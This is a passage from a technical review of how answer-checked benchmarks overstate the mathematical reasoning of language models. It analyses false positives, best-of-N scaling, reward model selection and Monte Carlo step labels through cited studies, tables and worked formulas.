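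Within a single collection, experts also rejected a larger share of accepted solutions to harder problems. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before a checker accepted one, and had human experts re-examine a random selection of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of those that took up to two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight.

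Harder problems usually need longer solutions, which leave more room for errors, so Wang and colleagues compared the lengths of the submitted solutions. They don't name the unit, but it is probably tokens, the word fragments that language models write in.

| Average length | MATH | AIME | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submitted solutions | 572 | 1,117 | 880 |
| Solutions with the right answer | 537 | 973 | 702 |
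| False positives | 876 | 1,169 | 1,019 |

False positives are longer than the average right-answer solution by 63% on MATH, 20% on AIME and 45% on Omni-MATH. The difference from sound solutions is somewhat larger, because the right-answer average includes the false positives. On MATH, even the shortest false positive (550) is longer than the average right-answer solution.

Length does not explain the differences between benchmarks, though. Solutions to Omni-MATH problems were shorter than solutions to AIME problems in every row of the table, yet Omni-MATH had the higher false positive rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that difficulty itself plays a critical role. Within a benchmark, too, length may only be a sign of difficulty. The longest solutions are probably to the problems that are hardest for the model, in which case shorter solutions to the same problems would be no sounder.

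The averages also show that these comparisons might involve very few false positives. Lengths are whole numbers, so the unrounded MATH average of 875.75 for false positives requires the number of solutions to be a multiple of four (at least for any number up to 50). It could therefore come from as few as four solutions. By the same reasoning, the AIME average of 1,169.17 requires at least six.

Length would be a poor filter for false positives, because their lengths overlap with those of sound solutions. On AIME, the false positives ranged in length from 588 to 1,780, and the longest solution with a correct answer, at 2,217, was sound.

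Wang and colleagues also looked for a signal in the policy models' internal activations. They plotted the activations each model produced for its own solutions using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Solutions that the annotators accepted and solutions with wrong answers formed fairly distinct clusters. False positives were scattered across both, with a slight tendency to lie near the wrong answers.

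This is weak evidence that false positives are hard to detect from a model's activations. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in the activations, so two groups that overlap in the plot can still be easy to separate in the original space. Training a classifier on the full activations would test this more directly.

### A model that reasons at length

The Llama and Qwen models in the main experiments write fairly short solutions. Newer reasoning models first produce a long chain of thought, in which they try ideas and correct themselves, and then write a separate answer. Wang and colleagues ran one small check on such a model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used weighted voting with N = 64 on the AIME problems and judged only the written answer for false positives.

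The model got 69 of the 90 final answers right. In two of the 69, the written answer contained an error although the chain of thought was correct. The model had apparently solved these two problems and then explained them badly, but a user who sees only the written answer cannot tell this from bad reasoning.

Two out of 69 is about 3%, but this rate is not comparable to the 16% false positive rate for the small Qwen model. Wang and colleagues also observed that a large proportion of the written answers left out critical details, which made the reasoning difficult to verify. Such an omission would count as a false positive in a solution from one of the other models. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the 69 answers had such omissions, so the rate could be close to 3% or many times higher, depending on whether one counts them as false positives.

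The right treatment isn't obvious, because it depends on the purpose of the grading. The chain of thought is better evidence of whether the model can do mathematics, and a terse write-up does no harm for that purpose. But the omissions matter as much as they do for Llama if the question is whether a reader can rely on the submitted solution.

### Memorised answers

Hand graders can tell whether a solution is sound, but not whether the model worked it out. For example, in one AIME response, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gives 245 without any calculation.

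The task takes all ordered pairs (A, B) of subsets of {1, …, n} that have the same size, and defines Sₙ as the sum of the sizes of their intersections. It then asks for the remainder when p + q is divided by 1000, where p/q is S₂₀₂₂/S₂₀₂₁ in lowest terms. Po-Shen Loh's *2022 AIME I Problem 12*, a web page on this problem, suggests counting, for each element, the pairs in which both subsets contain it. If both subsets have size k, there are $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ ways to complete each of them, so the sum is

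$$S_n = n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}^2 = n\binom{2n-2}{n-1}.$$

The ratio then simplifies to

$$\frac{S_{2022}}{S_{2021}} = \frac{2022 \cdot 8082}{2021^2} = \frac{16{,}341{,}804}{4{,}084{,}441},$$

which is already in lowest terms. The numerator and denominator add up to 20,426,245, and the remainder is 245. None of this is in the response.

The model could have seen the answer. People were discussing the problem on Art of Problem Solving (2022), a website for competition mathematics, by 9 February 2022, more than two years before Meta released Llama 3.1. These dates don't show whether the model memorised the answer.

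Evidence from related models points the other way, if anything. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of a benchmark problem and checked whether they could continue it word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems in MATH500, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On AIME 2024, the figures were 20% (6 of 30 problems) and zero. Neither model completed any problem from AIME 2025, which was held after both were released. Wu and colleagues did not test AIME 2022 or the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which could have memorized more than the 8B model.

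The Qwen developers had tried to prevent this. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* describes a filter that removed training text sharing long runs of words with test problems. The developers used it to screen for MATH problems throughout training and for AIME 2024 problems in the later stages. They do not list AIME 2022 or 2023, which supply 60 of the 90 AIME problems that Wang and colleagues used. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that the filter missed a great deal of overlap with MATH.

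Memorisation can push the false positive rate in either direction. A model that remembers only an answer will tend to produce false positives, as Llama may have done with 245. But a model that remembers a whole worked solution can write out sound reasoning it could not have found itself, and a human grader will accept it. In one example from Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B is given the first 40% of a MATH problem, fills in the rest of the question, and then solves it correctly with full reasoning. If the Qwen models in the hand-grading study recalled solutions like this, their false positive rates would be higher on new problems, and part of their advantage over Llama comes from memorisation. Repeating the hand grading on problems written after the models' release would show how large that part is.

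## Why does the gap remain as N grows?

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one has the right answer, but it does not improve the reasoning behind right answers, because the policy model generates every sample in the same way. If the reward model scores flawed reasoning as highly as sound reasoning, a right answer to a given problem is as likely to rest on flawed reasoning at N = 256 as at N = 1. Across a benchmark, the false positive rate can rise, because the additional problems solved with more samples are mostly harder ones.

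### One problem

Suppose each sample independently has the right answer and sound reasoning with probability v, the right answer but flawed reasoning with probability f, or a wrong answer with probability 1 − v − f. Suppose also that the reward model always picks a right answer if the samples contain one, that its choice among right-answer solutions doesn't depend on their reasoning, and that the answer checker makes no mistakes.

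All N samples are wrong with probability (1 − v − f)^N. In every other case the system submits a right answer, which is sound with probability v/(v + f). So

$$A_N = 1-(1-v-f)^N, \qquad M_N = \frac{v}{v+f}\,\bigl[1-(1-v-f)^N\bigr].$$

N appears only inside the bracket. With v = 0.3 and f = 0.1, for example, one sample gives an automatic accuracy of 40% and a manual accuracy of 30%. Eight samples give 98% and 74%, and with unlimited samples the two approach 100% and 75%. The false positive rate stays at 25%, but the gap grows from 10 points to 25 because that rate applies to more accepted solutions.

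The argument requires the reward model to ignore the reasoning, but not to always find a right answer, which would be a generous assumption. If the reward model sometimes picks a wrong answer, A and M fall in the same proportion, so M is still v/(v + f) times A. A reward model that is better at finding right answers therefore raises both accuracies without lowering the false positive rate.

### Easy and hard problems together

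In a made-up example, half of a benchmark's problems are easy (v = 0.6, f = 0.03) and half are hard (v = 0.001, f = 0.01). Among solutions that reach the right answer, about 5% are flawed for an easy problem, compared with 91% for a hard one.

| N | Easy problems with an accepted answer | Hard problems with an accepted answer | Automatic accuracy | Manual accuracy | Gap (points) | False positive rate |
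|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 1.1% | 32.1% | 30.1% | 2 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 4.3% | 51.2% | 46.9% | 4 | 8.4% |
| 16 | ~100% | 16.2% | 58.1% | 48.4% | 10 | 16.8% |
| 64 | ~100% | 50.7% | 75.4% | 49.9% | 25 | 33.8% |
| 256 | ~100% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 51.9% | 45 | 46.5% |

By N = 16, the system has found a right answer to nearly every easy problem, so all later gains come from hard ones. Between N = 16 and N = 256, automatic accuracy rises by 39 points but manual accuracy rises by only 3.5, because only one in eleven of the newly accepted solutions is sound. The benchmark's false positive rate rises from 6% to 47%, even though the rate on each problem stays the same.

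Under these assumptions, the gap can't shrink as N grows. Each problem contributes to the gap f/(v + f) times the chance of having found a right answer, and that chance only goes up with N. The false positive rate could rise or fall. It would stay constant if right answers were equally reliable on every problem, and it would fall if they were more reliable on the hard ones.

The example also shows why a false positive rate measured at one N may be badly wrong at another. Someone who hand-graded single samples here would find a false positive rate of 6.2%. If they applied that rate to the automatic accuracy at N = 256, they would estimate a manual accuracy of 91%, but the true figure is 52%.

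### Which problems the extra samples solve

Real benchmarks mix problems of very different difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, looked at 128 MATH problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly 27% of the time on average. If the rate were 27% on every problem, ten samples would include a right answer for 96% of them. The measured rates for the individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

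A formula used by Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, shows how the newly solved problems change as N grows. Let p be the chance that one sample has the right answer, which is v + f in the notation above. The chance that k samples fail and the next one succeeds is

$$p(1-p)^k,$$

which is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). The second sample is therefore most useful on problems that the model gets right half the time, the 16th on problems it gets right one time in 16, and the 256th on problems it gets right one time in 256.

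It is less certain, though plausible, that right answers to such problems usually come from flawed reasoning. A sound solution to a hard problem needs every step to be correct, while a guess, a half-remembered answer or a pair of cancelling errors can produce the right answer however hard the problem is. On AIME, for instance, 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. As problems get harder, v can therefore fall to zero while f stays above zero.

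The hand-graded evidence also supports this. Zheng and colleagues found more flawed reasoning on harder benchmarks. Rao and colleagues found the same pattern on harder problems within one collection, which is closer to the situation here.

The 91% in the example is still far higher than any rate they measured. If the hard problems had the ProcessBench rate for Omni-MATH, 51.8%, and everything else stayed the same, manual accuracy at N = 256 would be 70% and the gap would be 27 points instead of 45. The Omni-MATH rate may be too low for hard problems, since it averages over all the problems the models solved, including ones they solve often. But the small Qwen model's rate on AIME at N = 256 was only 16%, and the gap that Wang and colleagues observed isn't enough to tell whether the rate rises with N.

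Some systems give harder problems more samples, which would strengthen the shift. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation between inputs and found at least 13 that give the hardest inputs the most attempts. Bae also tested policies that use past results to choose which problem to try next, and their benefit nearly disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers. These policies work only if false acceptances are rare compared with the model's success rate. If a flawed solution with the right answer counts as a false acceptance, the hard problems in the example fail that condition, because the system accepts ten flawed solutions for every sound one.

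### What changes when the highest score wins

Iyengar proves a more general version of the formula for M. A verifier of any kind accepts or rejects each sample, and the system submits a randomly chosen accepted sample, or fails if there is none. Let s be the probability that the verifier accepts a sample, and a the probability that it accepts the sample and the sample is correct. Then the system succeeds with probability

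$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\bigl[1-(1-s)^N\bigr].$$

The system's success rate can't exceed a/s, however many samples it draws. The bracketed term is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one sample, and a randomly chosen accepted sample is correct with probability a/s. If "correct" means sound and the verifier accepts every sample with the right final answer and no others, then a = v and s = v + f, which gives the formula for M.

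Best-of-N, however, submits the highest-scoring solution rather than a random accepted one. Iyengar shows that its success rate converges, as N grows, to the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than a/s.

Take the problem with v = 0.3 and f = 0.1 again, and suppose the reward model's scores fall into three bands.

| Score band | Sound | Right answer, flawed reasoning | Wrong answer |
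|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Middle | 29% | 9% | 0% |
| Bottom | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The reward model separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a few flawed solutions with right answers score high enough to make up half of the top score band. With a handful of samples, the selected solution usually comes from the middle band, where about three in four solutions are sound. With hundreds of samples, it almost always comes from the top band. Manual accuracy therefore rises from 30% at N = 1 to 71% at N = 8, then falls to 57% at N = 64 and 50% at N = 256, while automatic accuracy climbs to 100%. Choosing at random among the solutions with right answers would have given 75% manual accuracy.

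If the top band instead held 1.8% sound and 0.2% flawed solutions, with the totals unchanged, manual accuracy would approach 90%. Two reward models equally good at finding right answers can therefore produce very different manual accuracies because of how they score a small fraction of the samples.

Iyengar's measurements include one case of each kind. The scores came from Weaver, a system that combines several weaker scorers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring solution was right 86% to 93% of the time for N from 4 to 64, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected each solution. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring solution was right only about 43% of the time, and a single judge call did better at 46% to 49%. These figures count right final answers, so they don't show whether top-scoring solutions are better reasoned.

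Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the same kind of limit from the scorer's *ROC curve*. To draw this curve, one starts with a threshold above every score and gradually lowers it, plotting the share of correct solutions that pass against the share of incorrect ones that pass. If a sample is correct with probability π and the curve starts with slope m, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

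$$\frac{m\pi}{m\pi + (1-\pi)}.$$

In the three-band example, counting only sound solutions as correct, π is 0.3. The top band holds 1/30 of the sound solutions and 1/70 of all the others, so the slope is 70/30, or about 2.3, and the limit is 50%, as before. Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls as N grows if the curve is concave, meaning it only gets flatter as the threshold drops. The example's curve is not concave, because it steepens to a slope of about 7.5 in the middle band.

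Dorner and colleagues also prove that little can be inferred about the limit from results at small N. For any scorer whose accuracy levels off below 100%, there are other scorers that match it arbitrarily closely up to any chosen N and then approach 0% or 100%. The divergence in their experiments was milder. On one GSM8K question, several scorers had almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, a scorer with 4 billion parameters and one with 32 billion performed alike with few samples and differed with more. They graded only final answers, but the theorem holds for any yes-or-no standard of correctness, including a human grader's. Hand grading at N = 4 therefore cannot establish hand-graded accuracy at N = 256.

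### The independence assumption

Iyengar's formula assumes that samples are independent for a given problem, and Iyengar warns that duplicated or near-duplicated answers could bias its predictions, especially at large N. This assumption is not very restrictive for plain best-of-N, because solutions drawn separately from the same prompt are independent even if many of them are nearly identical. If a model uses the same wrong approach to a problem every time, its v for that problem is zero.

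Independence fails in tree search, where solutions share their opening steps. If all four solutions from one tree of a diverse verifier tree search inherit a flawed step, they behave more like one sample than four, so using N = 256 in the formula would overstate the chance of finding a right answer. The same problem arises when a model revises earlier attempts.

The formula is also harder to apply in practice because v and f differ from problem to problem. It holds for each problem separately, but averaging the rates first gives the wrong result, as the two-group example showed. Iyengar used the formula to predict how much nine judge calls would improve on one for GPQA at N = 64. The predicted gain was 10 points using the judges' average error rates and 4.6 using each problem's own rates. The actual gain was 4.8.

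### The same effect in computer code

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on programming problems, where a fuller set of tests can replace a human grader. They used two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original tests miss many bugs. They sampled programs from a model until one passed the original tests, then ran that program on a much larger hidden set of tests. If it failed the hidden tests, they counted it as a false positive.

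Weaker models had more false positives among their passing programs, which limits how much resampling can help them. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model cannot catch up with any number of samples. Several weaker models were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

Iyengar analysed the same HumanEval samples and found a false positive rate of 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. This result and the seemingly opposite one from Stroebl and colleagues can both be true, because Iyengar divides the number of wrong programs that pass by all wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues divide it by all passing programs, as φ does. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Then about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5%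 of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 12%.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the false positive rate rises with the number of attempts. This surprised them at first, because each sample is drawn independently. The rate rose because most problems were either easy or hard for a given model. The easy ones passed within a few attempts, so the remaining attempts went to hard ones.

They summarise this in a two-group model like the one above, but with measured values. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of the problems are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the other 42%, the hard ones, 13% of the time. The original tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, Iyengar's formula gives the share of passing programs that are correct as 96% on easy problems and 37% on hard ones. The overall false positive rate is then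 16% after one attempt and approaches 28% with unlimited attempts. This rise is much smaller than in the made-up example, mainly because the model still solves the hard problems fairly often.

Next, they gave each correct program a value of 1, each false positive a penalty, and a problem with no passing program a value of 0. With up to 200 attempts available, and ignoring the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number was at most five for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. With a large enough penalty, it was zero. The measured values for Llama 3.1 8B show why. One attempt at a hard problem produces a correct program 13% of the time and a false positive 22% of the time, so with a penalty of 1, each attempt loses value on average. With that penalty, the best number of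 attempts in the two-group model is two, and by then nearly all the easy problems have a passing program.

The false positive rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### What carries over to mathematics

The shift towards harder problems should also occur in mathematics, since it requires only that problems vary in difficulty and that the hard ones have a higher share of flawed solutions. Stroebl and colleagues' warning about evaluation should apply too. They could detect the gap only because they graded solutions with better tests than they used to select them. Mathematical benchmarks usually lack a better test for grading, since an outcome reward model's training labels and the answer checker are both based on the final answer.

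The finding that a small number of attempts works best does not transfer as easily to best-of-N. In the code experiments, a system that found no passing program submitted nothing and was not penalized, so a further attempt could do harm by producing a buggy program that passed. Best-of-N always submits a solution. On a hard problem, if that solution isn't a flawed one with the right answer, it usually has a wrong answer, which a human grader would also reject. More samples therefore don't lower manual accuracy unless the reward model's top-scoring solutions are worse than the rest, as in the three-band example. The code experiments had no ranking, so they can't show how often that happens.

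False positives also have different consequences in mathematics than in programming. A buggy program that passes its tests can still fail when someone runs it, whereas a flawed solution that passes an answer check still gives the right answer. The flaw doesn't matter to someone who only wants the answer, but it does matter to a student learning the method or a developer training a new model on the solution.

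It is unclear whether weaker models also have higher false positive rates in mathematics, because the hand-graded comparisons between models disagree.

### When the gap would shrink

The gap would be smaller if the reward model preferred sound reasoning among solutions with the right answer. In the best case, the system would submit a sound solution whenever it had one, and manual accuracy on a problem would be

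$$M_N = 1-(1-v)^N.$$

In the two-group example, a perfect reward model raises manual accuracy at N = 256 from 52% to 61%, which still leaves a gap of 36 points. Only one in a thousand samples for a hard problem is sound, so most hard problems have no sound solution among their 256 samples. With such a model, the gap would widen until about N = 240 and then narrow slowly, to 2.5 points at N = 3,000. Real reward models fall well short of this, as Zheng and colleagues found when they tested process reward models on harder problems.

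The gap would also be small if f were close to zero. This is nearly true of grade-school problems, where most models have a high v and few right answers are flawed. It is true by design for formal proofs, which a program checks line by line. Stroebl and colleagues treat the proof checker as a verifier with no false positives, so more samples can only help. Among other problems, those with hard-to-guess answers should have a lower f than those with a short list of possible answers.

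How close f is to zero also depends on which errors count. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 written chains of reasoning that contained an error but reached the right answer. In eight of them, the model made the error while exploring an idea or explicitly repaired it later. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that didn't change the conclusion. Only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. One of the questions was about the physics of a violin, so the proportions may not hold for competition mathematics. Under their rules, Wang and colleagues would excuse the repaired errors but might well count the seven slips, since they counted the wrong decimal in the cube-root problem. The 24 solutions could therefore contain two false positives or nine, depending on the rules used.

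## Can a better reward model pick out the sound solutions?

A reward model could narrow the gap by scoring sound solutions above flawed ones with the same answer. Most open reward models do this badly because their training labels come from final answers. A few trained on cleaner labels for each step catch more than half of the flawed solutions. It is unclear how much this improves best-of-N, because their developers grade the selected solutions only by their final answers.

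### How a flawed step gets a good label

Process reward models can avoid the mislabelling that affects outcome reward models, because they score individual steps, but paying people to label steps is expensive. Many developers use *Monte Carlo estimation* instead. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model finish it K times, and compare the final answers with the key. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, define two kinds of label. If $a_k$ is the answer of the k-th continuation and $a^*$ is the key, then

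$$\text{soft label} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}(a_k = a^*), \qquad \text{hard label} = \max_{k}\,\mathbf{1}(a_k = a^*).$$

The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does.

Both labels measure whether the language model can still reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is right. In the marble problem, sample 4 gets its six mixed-colour pairs by counting marbles. A continuation only has to add the yellow pair to reach the right answer, 7, so this bad step would almost certainly get a hard label of 1.

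If each continuation succeeds with probability q, the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. With K = 8, a flawed step whose continuations each have a 10% chance of success gets a good label 57% of the time. On a hard problem, a correct step whose continuations each have a 5% chance of success also gets a bad label 66% of the time.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven Qwen models with PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues released. The labels matched on only 61% to 67% of steps, and larger models did no better than small ones. Xie and colleagues attribute the undeserved good labels to self-correction, in which a continuation fixes the earlier mistake. But sample 4 shows that a mistake can also go uncorrected without making the final answer wrong.

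Zhang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step and found that the more successful continuations they required to label a step correct, the worse their reward models became at both selecting answers and finding errors. A stricter rule presumably mislabels too many correct steps on hard problems. However, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which covers models that also read images, reports that steps with very few successful continuations act like bad steps mislabelled as correct and harm training. Both results could hold if some of these steps are good and others are bad. Leaving them out may then work better than relabelling them.

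A related weakness of human labels is that they can mark more steps as correct than as wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that even a wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first serious error. This imbalance partly explains why reward models score plausible but wrong steps too highly.

### Selecting answers versus finding errors

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on four sets of labels. They tested how well each model found errors on ProcessBench and how well it selected answers in best-of-8 sampling from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on problems from seven benchmarks.

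| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (public Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement (same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, the two measures rank the label sources in opposite orders. The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, which use the same solutions. The model trained on human labels leads on ProcessBench even though those labels cover fewer solutions, all to MATH problems.

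The best-of-8 differences are too small to show that Monte Carlo labels produce a better selector. More than two thirds of the one-point difference between the second and fourth rows comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math. A majority vote over the same eight samples scored 66.2%, and none of the four models beat it. The safer conclusion is that best-of-8 accuracy barely reflects a very large difference in the models' ability to find errors.

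Training on Monte Carlo labels can also make a reward model reject sound solutions. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on Math-Shepherd labels was lenient, accepting 94% of sound solutions but finding the first error in only 7% of faulty ones. The model trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels found the first error in 13% of faulty solutions but accepted only 41% of sound ones. It often made both kinds of mistake, as one would expect if many of its training labels marked correct steps as wrong and many others marked wrong steps as correct.

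### Flawed solutions with right answers

The most relevant part of ProcessBench is the 521 solutions that have a right answer but contain a faulty step. Zhang and colleagues report how often each reward model located the faulty step, averaged over the four benchmarks. GSM8K makes up a quarter of that average but has only 7 of the 521 solutions, so the table also gives the rate over all 521, calculated from the benchmark results.

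| Reward model | Faults located, average of four benchmarks | Faults located, all 521 cases | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 3.8% | 3.6% | 64.3% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 9.7% | 11.7% | 64.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.9% | 14.0% | 64.2% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 16.5% | 64.8% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.4% | 21.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human labels | 38.2% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
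| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 55.7% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 65.6% | 69.3% |

Skywork-PRM-7B drops the most when every case counts equally, because it located 4 of the 7 faults on GSM8K but only about one in six overall. The first and sixth models differ by a factor of nine in how many faults they locate, but by only 0.6 points in best-of-8 accuracy. A respectable best-of-8 score is therefore poor evidence that a reward model can judge reasoning.

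Zhang and colleagues released the last two models. They started with Monte Carlo labels for 3 million solutions, had a 72-billion-parameter language model check the same steps, and kept only the 1.5 million solutions where the two methods agreed about the error. Their models lead the others in both columns, so a model can be good at finding errors and also score well on best-of-8.

These detection rates allow a rough estimate of how much a reward model could lower the false positive rate φ. Suppose that it flags a share d of the flawed solutions with right answers and a share w of the sound ones, and that the system submits a random right-answer solution with no flag. The new rate is

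$$\varphi' = \frac{\varphi(1-d)}{\varphi(1-d) + (1-\varphi)(1-w)}.$$

With the ProcessBench figures for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the rate falls from 19% to about 6% on MATH, and from 52% to about 33% on Omni-MATH. With the figures for the model trained on Math-Shepherd labels, the rate barely changes on either benchmark. Real best-of-N submits the top-scoring solution instead of a random unflagged one, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. But even a strong reward model seems likely to miss many flawed solutions on the hardest problems, and there may be no sound solution to choose.

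Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, the selector in the whole-solution experiments of Wang and colleagues, scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench and wrongly flagged errors in roughly half of the sound solutions. Yet its best-of-8 accuracy was 68.9%, second only to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The ProcessBench score may understate its ability to rank solutions, because Zhang and colleagues had to give it partial solutions, which it was not built to judge as an outcome reward model. However, its training labels did not distinguish sound from unsound reasoning among solutions with right answers. The persistent gap in the hand-grading study may therefore be partly due to this choice of selector, and the same experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B might find a smaller gap.

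### Why a stricter reward model can lose points

Two hypothetical reward models choose solutions to the same 100 problems. The lenient one chooses 60 sound solutions, 10 flawed solutions with right answers, and 30 solutions with wrong answers. Its automatic accuracy is 70% and its manual accuracy is 60%.

The strict model marks down all ten flawed solutions. For three of those problems, the samples include a sound solution, which it submits instead. For the other seven, they don't, and it submits the next-best solution, which has a wrong answer. Automatic and manual accuracy are now both 63%. Using the strict model therefore raises manual accuracy by three points but lowers automatic accuracy by seven, so a developer who compares the two models by automatic accuracy would discard the better one.

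Zhang and colleagues argue that this kind of pressure has already turned some process reward models back into outcome reward models. They checked which step scored lowest in each of the eight sampled solutions. For four open models (both EurusPRM versions, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), the final step, which usually contains the answer, scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions. If the system multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum, the lowest score has the most influence, so selection with these models often depends mainly on how plausible the answer looks.

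A low score on the final step can be correct, since some solutions do go wrong there. But on the same solutions, the team's own models gave the final step the lowest score much less often, which makes the explanation more convincing.

Monte Carlo training also changes how the scores should be combined. Each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so multiplying them counts the same chance repeatedly. The last score already reflects the whole solution. This may be why Snell and colleagues, who trained on Monte Carlo labels, got their best results by using only the last step's score. Zhang and colleagues found the same for several models trained this way, though Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B did slightly better with the minimum score (64.5%) than with the last (64.1%). Using only the last score makes a process reward model even more like an outcome reward model.

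### When more search lowers the score

Reward models also overrate wrong answers, a failure that is easier to notice. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues blamed this for the fall in accuracy they saw beyond 400 samples per problem.

With newer reward models, accuracy can start to fall after far fewer samples. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested reward models on solutions from three policy models to seven benchmarks, five of them mathematical. With an 8-billion-parameter process reward model from RLHFlow, average accuracy rose from 38.2% with one sample to 40.2% with two, then fell to 35.5% with 64. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, accuracy reached 50.6% with 64 samples and was still rising. These averages include a programming benchmark on which conventional reward models deteriorated badly, so the decline in mathematics alone was probably smaller.

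In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found a related problem in beam search, another kind of tree search. At each step, their search generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept. They compared its coverage with that of ordinary repeated sampling at the same number of finished solutions.

With one finished solution, search guided by a process reward model beat repeated sampling by more than 20 points on GSM8K. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points, despite generating many more candidate steps. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. Search fell further behind on harder problems. When guided by a model that predicts the chance of success, it trailed repeated sampling by 3 points on the easiest MATH level and 24 on the hardest.

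Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of the failures in that second kind of search to selection, meaning that the policy model had produced a promising partial solution but the reward model had discarded every such candidate at some step. However, they counted a partial solution as promising if any of 4 continuations (on GSM8K) or 16 (on MATH) reached the right answer, which is the same hard Monte Carlo label. They could therefore have blamed the reward model for rightly discarding a flawed partial solution.

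The same weakness may lead a reward model to overrate both wrong answers and right answers reached through flawed reasoning, but only the wrong answers lower accuracy as measured by automatic checking. If that accuracy starts to fall as more solutions are sampled, it is a sign that the model overrates wrong answers, but a steady rise is no evidence that the model recognizes flawed reasoning.

### Reasoning models as step evaluators

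One can ask a reasoning model to check the steps instead of training a reward model on step labels. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* does this with 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 that have no special training as graders. The evaluator reads the problem and the earlier steps, reasons about the current step, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The probability it gives to 1 is the step's score. In a separate run, the same model evaluates the whole solution, and the system averages the two results.

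The larger evaluator scored 78.6 on ProcessBench, about the same as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (78.3), and 82.8 when it judged each step several times and took a vote. When it chose from 8 samples using the combined score, average accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 50.6% when Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B chose from 64.

The study presents step checking as a filter for false positives, meaning solutions that the whole-solution judge accepts although they contain errors. To test this, it first kept solutions that the whole-solution judge rated above 0.99, then let the step evaluator choose among them. This beat the whole-solution judge alone. But the test counted right final answers, so it shows that step checking removes overrated wrong answers. It doesn't show that the filter removes flawed solutions with right answers. (The false positive rates of 3.8% and 3.5% in the study also concern wrong answers that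 the step evaluator accepted.)

More direct evidence comes from the same study's hand check of 90 solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that had right answers but contained a step the smaller evaluator had flagged.

| What the flagged step contained | Solutions |
|---|---|
| An error that the solution never corrected | 32 |
| An error that the solution corrected later | 8 |
| Correct reasoning | 21 |
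| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 17 |
| Correct text cut in an awkward place | 12 |

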